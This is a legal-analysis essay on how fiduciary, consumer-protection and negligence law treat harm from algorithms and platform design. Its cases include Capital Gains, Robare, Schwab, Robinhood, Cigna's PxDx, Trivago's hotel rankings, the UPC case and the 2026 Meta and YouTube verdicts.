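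Examiners are also asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). Such questions may prompt firms to check their software, but they create no duty to test it for conflicts.

### How little intent an adviser's breach requires

The law that still applies to advisers comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and a Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). Capital Gains sold a newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as long-term investments, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It did not tell subscribers about its own trades.

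The lower courts refused the SEC an injunction because it had not shown that the firm intended to harm its clients or had caused them a loss. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to one. It held that although the Act prohibits fraud, the SEC did not need to prove intent to harm or actual loss, because Congress had recognized advisers as fiduciaries. An adviser must eliminate or at least disclose any conflict that might incline it, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. Even if the firm believed every recommendation in its newsletter, subscribers were entitled to know that it stood to gain if they followed its advice.

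In *Robare v. SEC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington set out how much fault the Act requires. The Robare Group, a small adviser in Texas, had an agreement with the brokerage Fidelity to be paid when its clients invested in certain funds. It received roughly $400,000 between 2005 and 2013. For years its official disclosures did not explain the arrangement properly, although the firm had paid compliance consultants to help with them. An SEC judge cleared the firm, but the commissioners found it negligent and fined the firm and its two owners $50,000 each.

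The court upheld the finding of negligence, which was enough for a breach of the Act's general ban on practices that operate as a fraud on clients. The owners knew about the payments and knew they had to disclose conflicts, so relying on the consultants did not excuse them. But the court threw out the SEC's finding that they had "willfully" left information out of a filing, because a person cannot willfully omit something through carelessness alone, and told the SEC to reconsider the penalties. The same omission therefore breached only the provision that did not require willfulness.

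Both firms knew about their own interests. Capital Gains knew it was trading, and Robare's owners knew that Fidelity was paying them. The word "unconsciously" covers an adviser who knows about an interest but doesn't notice its effect on the advice. This describes many cases of drifting software, because an adviser usually knows that its own funds earn it more, even if it doesn't know that its program has started to favour them. In its 2023 proposal, the SEC took the view that advisers who use such technology already had to consider whether it could bias their advice in this way.

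The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the fiduciary duty rejects a general warning that an adviser "may" have a conflict when it actually has one. But if the adviser has not discovered that its software favours the firm, a case based on negligence depends on whether a reasonable adviser would have tested for this. The withdrawn rule would have settled that question, which a court would now have to decide from industry practice, the firm's own policies and any warning signs.

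Brokers are less constrained than advisers, who owe a fiduciary duty throughout the relationship. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker must put a retail customer's interest first when it makes a recommendation, but a notification that a stock has risen may not count as one. The proposal would have covered such notifications either way, so its withdrawal matters more for trading apps than for advisers.

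### Schwab's cash and Robinhood's confetti

In 2022 three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab, a large brokerage company, paid $187 million to settle an SEC case about their robo-adviser. Schwab advertised the service as free of advisory fees, but its portfolios kept between about 6% and 29% of clients' money in cash. An affiliated bank lent the cash and kept the difference between what it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC found that from 2015 to 2018 Schwab told clients it set the cash levels by a disciplined method that aimed for the best return, even though Schwab's own analyses showed that the cash would reduce clients' returns under most market conditions. Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings.

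People at Schwab designed the conflict of interest, and the software only applied the percentages they had set. Schwab wanted revenue that could replace a fee. The harm was lower returns in most markets, which Schwab's own analysis had predicted, according to the SEC. A duty to test the software would therefore have added little. The SEC objected to what Schwab told clients, so ordinary disclosure law was enough for the case.

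In December 2020 the Massachusetts securities regulator alleged that Robinhood, the company behind a popular trading app, had used game-like features to push inexperienced customers to trade. These features included digital confetti after trades, lists of popular stocks and frequent notifications. Robinhood charged no commission and earned much of its revenue from trading firms that paid for its customers' orders. The complaint described one customer with no investment experience who made about 12,700 trades in just over six months.

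Massachusetts relied on its own new rule, which imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers when they give advice or recommendations. Robinhood replied that it recommended nothing and that its customers made their own decisions. It also sued to have the rule struck down and won before a trial judge in 2022, but the state's highest court reversed that decision in August 2023 and held that the regulator had the power to make the rule. Robinhood settled in January 2024, before any tribunal had decided whether its engagement features broke the rule. It paid $7.5 million, which also resolved claims about a data breach, and agreed to change the features.

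Robinhood's staff designed the confetti and the lists, and according to the regulator, the amount of trading resulted from these features. Robinhood's revenue could rise without the company wanting any particular customer to trade thousands of times. This case is closer to the notification example than Schwab is, because the alleged harm came through customers' reactions. But the regulator did not accuse an algorithm of discovering a harmful tactic by itself. Neither case shows how a court would treat a conflict that arose in training without any employee noticing.

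### Automated denials in health plans

Fiduciary duties also apply to automated decisions about health insurance. Under ERISA, a 1974 federal statute, companies that decide claims for many employers' health plans are fiduciaries. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, six patients sued the insurer Cigna over PxDx, a system that compares the treatments on a claim with preset criteria.

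The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. According to the complaint, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs also allege that the system saved Cigna money by denying claims the company used to pay, and that their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA.

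In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California assumed the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, as courts generally do at this stage. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also removed three plaintiffs from the fiduciary claim because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their requests, and the three offered no evidence in reply.

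The fiduciary claim survived for the others. Cigna did not dispute that it was a fiduciary, but argued that it had kept its promise because the plaintiffs themselves said that doctors used the system. The judge held that a plan which requires a decision by a medical director does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage, the plaintiffs only had to allege that Cigna had handed over a decision that the plan reserved for a doctor, and did not have to show that it wanted to deny valid claims. That reasoning depends on the wording of the plan, so it might not apply to an insurer that promised only a review "by Cigna".

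One plaintiff's experience supports the SEC's doubts about disclosure. Randall Rentsch received a letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but he says he learned what that meant only from a 2023 news article. The judge held that the letter did not clearly give him "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach, so his fiduciary claim was not too late at this stage.

The case has not reached trial. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they were sharing witness interviews with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar class action in Connecticut. The plaintiffs were by then Rentsch and another patient, Samantha Dababneh. The two sides asked the judge for a schedule in which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would end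 in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

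## Trivago's hotel rankings and misleading conduct without intent

Unlike investment advisers and health plan administrators, most websites that rank things have not undertaken to act for other people, so people who object to a ranking usually rely on consumer protection law, where the main issue is whether a business misled its customers. In 2018, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago, a hotel price comparison site that advertised that it found travellers the best price while ranking offers partly by how much booking sites paid it. The ACCC won without proving that anyone at Trivago meant to mislead.

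### How Trivago chose the top offer

Booking sites often sell rooms in the same hotel at different prices. For each hotel in its search results, Trivago put one of these offers in large green type, with white space around it and a green "View Deal" button. It listed three more offers beside this one in smaller type and kept the rest behind a "More Deals" button. Travellers paid Trivago nothing. When someone clicked on an offer, the booking site paid Trivago a fee that it had bid in advance, whether or not the person booked.

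According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), a program gave each offer a "composite score" and showed the highest scorer in green. The judgment calls this the Top Position Offer. The important inputs were the price, the fee and a "priority modifier" that adjusted the fee. Trivago said the modifier depended mainly on the quality of the booking site's web page. The score did not account for features such as free breakfast or free cancellation. Trivago also removed any offer whose fee was below a minimum, or whose expected revenue (the adjusted fee times the predicted chance of a click) was too low.

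The court kept the weights and the minimum fee confidential, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose an offer loses one point for each dollar of its price and gains five points for each dollar of its fee, and Trivago requires a fee of at least 20 cents.

| Offer | Price | Fee per click | Score | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $0.50 | −197.5 | Small type |
| B | $206 | $2.00 | −196.0 | Green, top position |
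| C | $190 | $0.10 | −189.5 | Nowhere |

B costs $6 more than A, but its extra $1.50 in fees is worth 7.5 points, so it ranks higher. C is the cheapest and would have ranked above both, but Trivago doesn't show it because its fee is too low.

### What the experts found in the code and data

Two computer scientists gave expert evidence, Bajanov for the ACCC and Professor Parkes for Trivago. They analysed Trivago's data for four capital cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018, and agreed that a more expensive offer took the top position over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. Most of the price differences were small, with the top offer within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings and within 10% in 88.7%. But when the top offer was not the cheapest, its fee was higher than the cheapest offer's 95.9% of the time, and the fee explained the choice better than any other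 factor. These figures include offers that Trivago had filtered out.

The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered overall. Bajanov trained a machine learning model to predict which offer would win, and in that model the fee had a relative importance of 53% to 59% and the price at most 1%. Parkes changed the inputs to Trivago's actual formula and measured how often the winner changed. He ranked the price first, at 45.5% to 60.0%, and the fee second, at 33.8% to 44.8%.

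Parkes thought Bajanov's method hid the effect of competition. He said that apartments in his own neighbourhood all rent for about the same amount, so a model of which ones people choose would suggest that natural light matters more than rent, even though nobody would visit an overpriced apartment. Similarly, A and B in the invented example have similar prices, so the fee determines which ranks higher. Yet B would lose more than 20 points if its price rose by 10%, and only one if its fee were cut by 10%.

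Justice Mark Moshinsky, the trial judge, found it unnecessary to choose between the methods because Bajanov's explained the results that travellers saw, while Parkes's explained how the formula would respond to a change. He noted that the fee was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures. That was enough for a case about misleading travellers, who saw only the results. Parkes's method would be more useful to an engineer who wanted to repair the ranking.

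Trivago also argued that the fee was a good proxy for quality, since booking sites will pay more for clicks likely to lead to bookings, and people are more likely to book attractive offers. Parkes checked 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. He found that where there were statistically significant differences in features such as free cancellation, the top offer tended to be better.

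Moshinsky did not accept that the fee measured quality. Neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not put a value on the extra features or looked at the offers that Trivago had removed. Trivago's own economist said that a booking site's profit margin also affects its bid, and a high margin does not benefit a traveller. Trivago called none of its own staff as witnesses, though they might have filled some of these gaps.

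### Liability without an inquiry into motive

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits businesses from engaging in conduct that misleads or is likely to mislead. A court works out what message the business conveyed, then decides whether that message would lead an ordinary, reasonable member of the audience into error. The test is objective, so the regulator does not have to prove what the business intended or that anyone was deceived.

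Trivago claimed in television advertisements that users could easily find "the ideal hotel for the best price", and Moshinsky took "best price" to mean the cheapest price. Trivago admitted that this message was misleading. The minimum fee alone made it misleading, because it sometimes kept the cheapest offer off the site.

The parties disagreed more over the green offer. Trivago said that its website did not present this offer as the cheapest and that other prices appeared nearby. Users who moved the cursor over an information button could read that the ranking reflected "compensation" from booking sites. Moshinsky held that the colour, size and position of the green offer conveyed that it was either the cheapest or better in some other way. He called the button's explanation "opaque", and many users would never have seen it. Over about 13 months, users clicked on a green offer in 20 million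 sessions, but the longer list of deals was on display in only 4.7 million.

Trivago appealed, arguing that the ACCC had to prove that the fee was the *primary* factor in choosing the top offer, and that the primary factor was price. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia rejected this and dismissed the appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). It was enough that in many cases the green offer was neither the cheapest nor better in any other way. Liability depended on the gap between the message and the results, whatever the reason for the gap. The outcome would therefore have been the same if a program had learned by itself to favour sites that paid high fees and no employee had noticed.

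A later case about Uber came closer to an accident of this kind. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Uber B.V* (2022), the company admitted two sets of misleading statements about price and had to pay A$21 million. One set was taxi fare estimates from an algorithm so inaccurate that the real fare was almost always below the estimated range. The ACCC did not have to show that Uber wanted the estimates to be wrong.

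### How state of mind came back at the penalty stage

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia set Trivago's penalty at A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. A court must consider all relevant matters when it sets such a penalty, and earlier cases list the "deliberateness" of the breach among them.

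Moshinsky found that Trivago's conduct in designing its website, advertisements and algorithm was "intentional (in the sense of not accidental)". This finding is narrow, since almost any company designs its products intentionally in that sense. The ACCC had made further claims about Trivago's state of mind, but he did not decide them and doubted that there was enough evidence to prove them. He also could not reach a conclusion about the role of senior managers. The New Daily (2022) reported that the conduct was "intentional, rather than accidental", which is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that he had found a plan to deceive.

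The appeal judges had come closer to finding such a plan. They wrote that it was difficult to avoid concluding that Trivago "chose to use unclear language" so that consumers would not get clear information about the fees. An employee had also written in an internal email that changing the size or colour of prices had a significant effect on users' behaviour, so at least one employee knew that the layout steered people. It remained undecided whether Trivago's managers knew that people misunderstood the green offer. The court never had to rule on whether, in the terms of *Feeney*, Trivago misled travellers "because of" the extra fees this brought in or merely "in spite of" the harm.

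Users' losses and Trivago's revenue had more effect on the amount. During the case period, from December 2016 to September 2019, users clicked about 57 million times on a green offer that was not the cheapest. They paid an estimated A$37 million more for rooms than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million more after cancellations. Trivago earned at least A$53 million more in fees from these clicks than it would have from clicks on the cheapest offers.

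Trivago argued that its real benefit was its profit, which it put at only A$1.7 million based on its Australian business's margin of 3.25%. Moshinsky considered the profit relevant but also counted most of the extra revenue as a benefit, because Trivago had spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising, which brought more people to the site. The penalty was about 26 times the profit Trivago calculated. Trivago had proposed A$15 million, half of what consumers had lost, but Moshinsky thought that amount would look like an acceptable cost of doing business. He reduced the penalty by 10% because Trivago had helped to prepare an agreed statement of facts. Trivago had no policies for complying with Australian consumer law until August 2019. There was no evidence that it had compensated anyone, and the penalty went to the government.

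A company can therefore owe a very large penalty even if no court has found that it meant to deceive. Such a penalty is easier to defend when its purpose is deterrence, as in Australian civil cases, than when its purpose is punishment. If companies expected penalties only when someone found written evidence of intent, they would have a reason to discourage employees from putting things in writing.

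### The American tests for deception and unfairness

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". States have their own consumer laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, and some states have brought consumer claims against Meta.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people do or buy. Fair (2019) adds that the agency need not prove actual injury. Intent is not part of the test. A green offer that looked like the best deal but was not would probably meet the test, since price is material to almost anyone booking a hotel.

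The FTC can also call a practice unfair even if it misleads nobody. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, the practice must cause consumers a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress later wrote this test into the statute. A small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm ordinarily does not count, so a feed that only makes its users unhappy would be a difficult case. The FTC had once also considered whether conduct was unethical or unscrupulous, but it wrote in 1980 that it had never relied on this as an independent ground and would not do so in future.

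A company's knowledge becomes important when the FTC seeks a civil penalty. The FTC generally cannot obtain one for a first deceptive or unfair act, but it can seek one from a company that violates an existing FTC order against it. It can also seek one from a company that breaks a specific FTC rule, if the company knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited by the rule. If the FTC has condemned a practice in a litigated order against one company, it can seek penalties from others that engage in the practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful.

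Refunds can also depend on state of mind. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of obtaining them. For an ordinary deceptive act, the agency must now win an order in its own proceedings and then satisfy a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An American regulator facing Trivago's conduct would therefore have had a good case on liability, but could not have obtained anything like A$44.7 million unless a specific rule or earlier order applied.

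The FTC's case against Amazon shows how much difference a specific statute makes. In 2023 the agency alleged that Amazon had designed its checkout pages so that millions of people joined Prime, its paid membership programme, without clearly agreeing to, and had made cancelling needlessly difficult. It also alleged that managers had slowed or rejected clearer designs because they would reduce membership. The FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 statute on subscriptions. A breach of that statute counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek penalties if the company had the necessary knowledge.

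In September 2025, a federal judge in Seattle ruled before trial that Amazon had broken the statute by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. That ruling did not depend on Amazon's intent. Days later, with the trial under way, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It admitted no wrongdoing, and no jury decided what its managers had known. According to the allegations, Amazon's pursuit of more members led to unwanted charges, and its managers knew about the problem from the company's own work on the pages. If that is right, people rather than an algorithm kept the harmful design in place.

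### A clerical error in Hungary

The European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that deceive, or are likely to deceive, the average consumer and so affect what they decide to buy or do. The leading case on intent reached the EU's highest court over a very small mistake.

In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Mr Szabó wanted to leave UPC, a Hungarian cable television company, at the end of the period he had paid for. UPC told him that his bill ran until 10 February 2011, but it ran only until 10 January. He cancelled from the February date, so UPC billed him another 5,243 forints (about €20) for weeks when he had also signed up with another provider. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, less than €100. A Budapest court cancelled the fine because UPC had not intended to mislead him and a single mistake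 with one customer was not a "practice".

The Court of Justice disagreed on both points. Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* notes that the court went against its Advocate General's advice in holding that false information given to a single consumer can be a misleading practice. The court also considered the lack of intent irrelevant. The directive lets national courts order a trader to stop even without proof of "intention or negligence". According to the passage quoted in IPPT's *Communication of erroneous information to only one single consumer*, a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader met the standard of professional diligence.

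The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-435/11. CHS Tour Services GmbH v Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013) had already established that a practice that misleads consumers is prohibited without any need to show a lack of professional diligence. An Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available only through its brochure on certain dates. The agency had been careful to secure this promise in its contracts, but the hotels then gave rooms to a competitor. A company whose ranking software misleads people despite thorough testing would be in the same position as the agency.

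The directive leaves penalties to each member state but requires them to be proportionate. In *UPC Magyarország*, the court said that a penalty may depend on how often the practice occurred, whether it was intentional and how much harm it did. Much as in Australia, intent can therefore affect the size of the penalty but not whether there was a breach.

This is close to strict liability. The objection that it is harsh on honest mistakes has some force in Mr Szabó's case, but someone had to bear the €20 cost, and UPC was better placed than he was to check its own dates.

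### If Trivago had promised nothing about price

The Australian case partly answers this question, because Trivago had stopped its "best price" advertisements by July 2018. The court still found that, until September 2019, the green offer was misleading, and so was the higher red price above it, which was sometimes for a different type of room. Dropping the promise seems to have affected the penalty more than liability. Moshinsky imposed a penalty equal to about 96% of Trivago's extra fees for the first 17 months and about 63% for the last ten, although the maximum penalty for each breach had risen roughly ninefold by then.

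Trivago might still have been liable with a plainer layout. The appeal judges wrote that users expect a search engine to rank results in the order likely to suit them best, so even an ordinary list implies that its results are in that order. But a site that wrote "booking sites pay us to appear here" in clear type beside the top offer would probably not mislead anyone about why it was there. Unlike a fiduciary, who would need informed consent to profit in this way, a comparison site can sell its top position if it discloses that it does so. It would also need to disclose any minimum fee, because an honest label on the offers it displays does not reveal that cheaper ones are missing.

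American deception law also covers omissions and misleading formats, and the FTC (2016) applied the usual test to advertisements that look like something else. This fits Trivago fairly well, since Moshinsky doubted that many travellers saw its listings as advertisements. If a court found no implied message, the FTC could still argue unfairness. At the average booking rate, those 57 million clicks led to roughly 1.7 million bookings, each costing a little over A$20 extra before cancellations. The total could be substantial, and the FTC's 1980 statement gives withholding critical price data as an example of an unfair practice. But Trivago could reply that travellers can check other websites and that the fees pay for a free service. The unfairness claim looks much weaker than the deception claim.

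The EU has since removed most of the doubt by amending its directive. Since May 2022, it has been unlawful in all circumstances to show consumers search results without clearly disclosing any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. Trivago told booking sites that higher bids made prominent display more likely, so its fees would probably count as such payments. The ban is harder to apply if a site charges every seller the same way and its software learns to favour the most profitable ones, because no seller has paid for a better position. But the amended directive also requires comparison sites to tell users the main parameters that determine a ranking. To comply, a company has to identify those parameters, just as an adviser has to identify conflicts of interest before disclosing them.

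## The Meta and YouTube trials over design that maximizes engagement

Trivago broke Australian consumer law because its green offer misled travellers about price. A social media feed can hold people for longer than is good for them without misleading anyone, so many Americans who sue over feeds claim negligence instead. In March 2026, two juries ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and neither had to find that anyone wanted to hurt a child. A jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled young people in New Mexico about the risks of its platforms. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their platforms.

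### What the Los Angeles jury decided

The plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube* was a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she testified that she withdrew from family and friends and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing fixation on supposed flaws in her appearance.

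Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user scrolls, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. They also blamed constant notifications and filters that beautify selfies. She had also sued Snapchat and TikTok, which settled before the trial. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending, and hers was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps both sides judge the strength of the others.

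The table paraphrases the questions about Meta in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), along with a later question on punitive damages.

| What the jurors had to decide | State of mind it required |
|---|---|
| Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram? | Carelessness |
| Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | None, since this is about causation |
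| Was Instagram dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way? | Meta knew or should have known |
| Would users fail to realize the danger? | Meta knew or should have known |
| Did Meta fail to give a warning that a reasonable operator would have given, and did this harm K.G.M.? | Carelessness |
| Did Meta act with malice, oppression or fraud? | At least conscious disregard of others' safety or rights, or deceit |

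The jurors answered every question against Meta. They also found that YouTube was negligent and that it knew or should have known of the danger to minors. They split 10–2 on negligence, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. A civil verdict in California needs nine of twelve votes.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube owes $1.8 million.

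The jurors decided questions about the companies' conduct, not whether the apps were defective products. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, nonetheless welcomed the verdict in *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) as support for treating platforms as products, like cars with faulty airbags. That would be a bigger step than finding the companies negligent, because American law often holds the maker of a defective product strictly liable.

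### What the companies wanted and what they knew

Two internal documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young people's time and knew that children under its age limit were using Instagram. According to one that Michigan Public quotes, Meta had to attract children as "tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens". In the other, Meta's staff reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents don't establish that Meta knew the app made anyone ill.

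K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jury that other documents proved that senior people at both companies knew of the harm. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes evidence of this kind in more detail. The judge cited testimony about an internal report from as early as 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". Meta's staff wrote in a 2020 presentation that teenagers are "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward because the part of the brain that restrains them is still maturing. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behavior associated with problematic use over a week, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be asleep.

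Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Los Angeles jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He asked why people would keep using a product if they felt their experience wasn't good. He was treating time spent as a fair measure of benefit. It may be for most users, but it gives equal weight to minutes from teenagers who can't stop scrolling, and Meta's own figures on problematic use suggested that this group was not small.

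The reported evidence does not suggest that either company wanted K.G.M. to be depressed or profited from her depression. Compulsive use is harder to separate from what they wanted if their objective was time on the platform, since users who cannot stop spend more time there. Lanier called the design of these features "the engineering of addiction". Under *Feeney*'s distinction, he could plausibly argue that the companies kept the features "because of" the compulsion. It seems much more likely that they kept them "in spite of" the depression and body dysmorphia.

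### The dispute over causation

Meta and Google argued that scientists have not proved that social media causes mental illness. They cited medical records indicating that K.G.M. suffered emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

The jurors did not have to decide that the apps were the only or main cause. Under California law, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, provided the contribution was more than remote or trivial. This test suits an illness with several causes. It also leaves jurors considerable freedom, because evidence of more depression among heavy users in a study of thousands of teenagers doesn't establish what happened to one girl in Chico. The companies' point about the therapist was fair, but the jury evidently gave more weight to the testimony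 of K.G.M. and the expert witnesses.

### Which conduct the verdict punishes

To award the $3 million in compensation, the jurors had to find that the companies failed to take reasonable care over the effects of trying to get more of K.G.M.'s time. They did not have to find that trying to get it was wrong in itself, so a company that maximized engagement carefully would have had a defence.

The other $3 million is punitive damages. The jurors recorded in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* that K.G.M. had proved malice, oppression or fraud by both companies with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than negligence requires. Under California's Civil Code, malice includes despicable conduct carried on with a willful and conscious disregard of the safety of others, as well as conduct meant to cause harm. A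 company has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved in the conduct or approved it.

The jurors answered a single question about all three grounds, so the verdict does not show which one they relied on. K.G.M.'s lawyers say in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google* that the trial judge later upheld the award on the basis of willful and conscious disregard for child safety. If so, the companies' offence was continuing to pursue more of users' time after their managers understood what this might do to children. That is close to recklessness as the Model Penal Code defines it. Massachusetts was protected in *Feeney* because it had acted only "in spite of" a known harm, but in California acting that way can double the damages a defendant owes.

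It also means that a company can owe more because it studied its users. Meta's research on teenagers probably helped prove conscious disregard, and a rival that had done no such research would have been harder to punish. The rival could still owe compensation, since jurors may find it careless not to check for harm. But the difference in what the two companies could owe gives managers a reason not to study their users.

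### Appeals and later cases

Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside. She refused on 9 June 2026, finding ample evidence for both liability and punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta appealed, and by mid-July YouTube had too, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported.

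The second Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict. The Daily Journal reports that R.K.C., a minor from Florida, reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claims against Meta without payment, days before jury selection. One verdict and one withdrawal are too few to predict what the defendants will owe in total, which would be about $12 billion if all 2,000 or so of the pending lawsuits ended like K.G.M.'s. School districts are pursuing related claims in federal court in Oakland, with six districts as test cases, according to Education Week (2026).

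### New Mexico's consumer case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. The jury phase of *New Mexico v. Meta* concerned the state's Unfair Practices Act, so the evidence covered what Meta had told people and what it had left out, as well as how its platforms worked. On 24 March 2026, the jury found that Meta had misled the public about risks to young users' mental health and about sexual exploitation.

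The Act forbids misleading statements that a business "knowingly" makes. In *Stevenson v. Louis Dreyfus Corp.* (1991), the New Mexico Supreme Court held that a business meets this requirement if it should have discovered, with reasonable diligence, that its statement was misleading, so carelessness can be enough. The Act also forbids unconscionable practices, such as taking advantage of a person's lack of knowledge or experience to a grossly unfair degree. The state can collect civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation only if the violation was willful.

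The jury found that Meta had acted willfully. According to MLex, it counted 37,500 violations, doubled the number to 75,000 because it also found a willful unconscionable practice, and fined Meta the maximum for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told the jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. Quartz reported that the state had wanted about $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users a month. To find that Meta willfully misled people about a danger, the jury did not have to find that anyone at Meta wanted the danger to exist.

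Meta said it would appeal the verdict, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026). In October 2026, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading statements on privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury found 43,899,720 willful violations. At $5,000 each, the penalties came to $219 billion, which the judge reduced. When a statute sets a penalty for each violation and the defendant has millions of users, the total depends far more on how violations are counted than on the penalty for each one.

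### A recommender that introduced predators to children

On 6 August 2026, in the second phase of the first case, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled without a jury that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. He found Meta liable under both New Mexico's nuisance statute, which applies only to someone who creates or maintains a nuisance "knowingly", and the older common law, which does not require knowledge.

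The clearest example in either case of an optimizer causing harm that nobody requested comes from Biedscheid's findings on Meta's account recommendations. Meta's software recommends accounts that a user is likely to engage with, and he found that it recommended vulnerable children to sexual predators whenever it predicted that this would lead to engagement. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest was "little girls".

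In an internal document from June 2019, Meta's staff reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people the company recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. In October 2020, an employee wrote in a chat that the feature People You May Know was responsible for 80% of the contacts between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

The state did not have to show that Meta wanted these introductions. Meta was aiming for engagement, and a system that predicts engagement does not distinguish a shared hobby from a sexual interest in children. But by June 2019, some of Meta's staff knew what the recommender was doing, which put them in much the same position as the owner of the feed who has read the survey. Biedscheid acknowledged that Meta significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit.

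The evidence on mental health was less specific to Meta. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that 21% of the 11- to 17-year-olds in New Mexico with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies have not definitively established a causal link. Biedscheid thought these experts had looked at the evidence too narrowly and accepted Ward's analysis. But Ward estimated the effect of social media as a whole, and more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than use Instagram. This did not excuse Meta, because its platforms only had to be a substantial cause, but it was one reason Biedscheid reduced what Meta had to pay.

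### A remedy that leaves the objective alone

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court could order the factory to clean up its emissions but could not order it to close or make something else. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as the pollution. The comparison suits a harmful side effect because factory owners do not set out to pollute.

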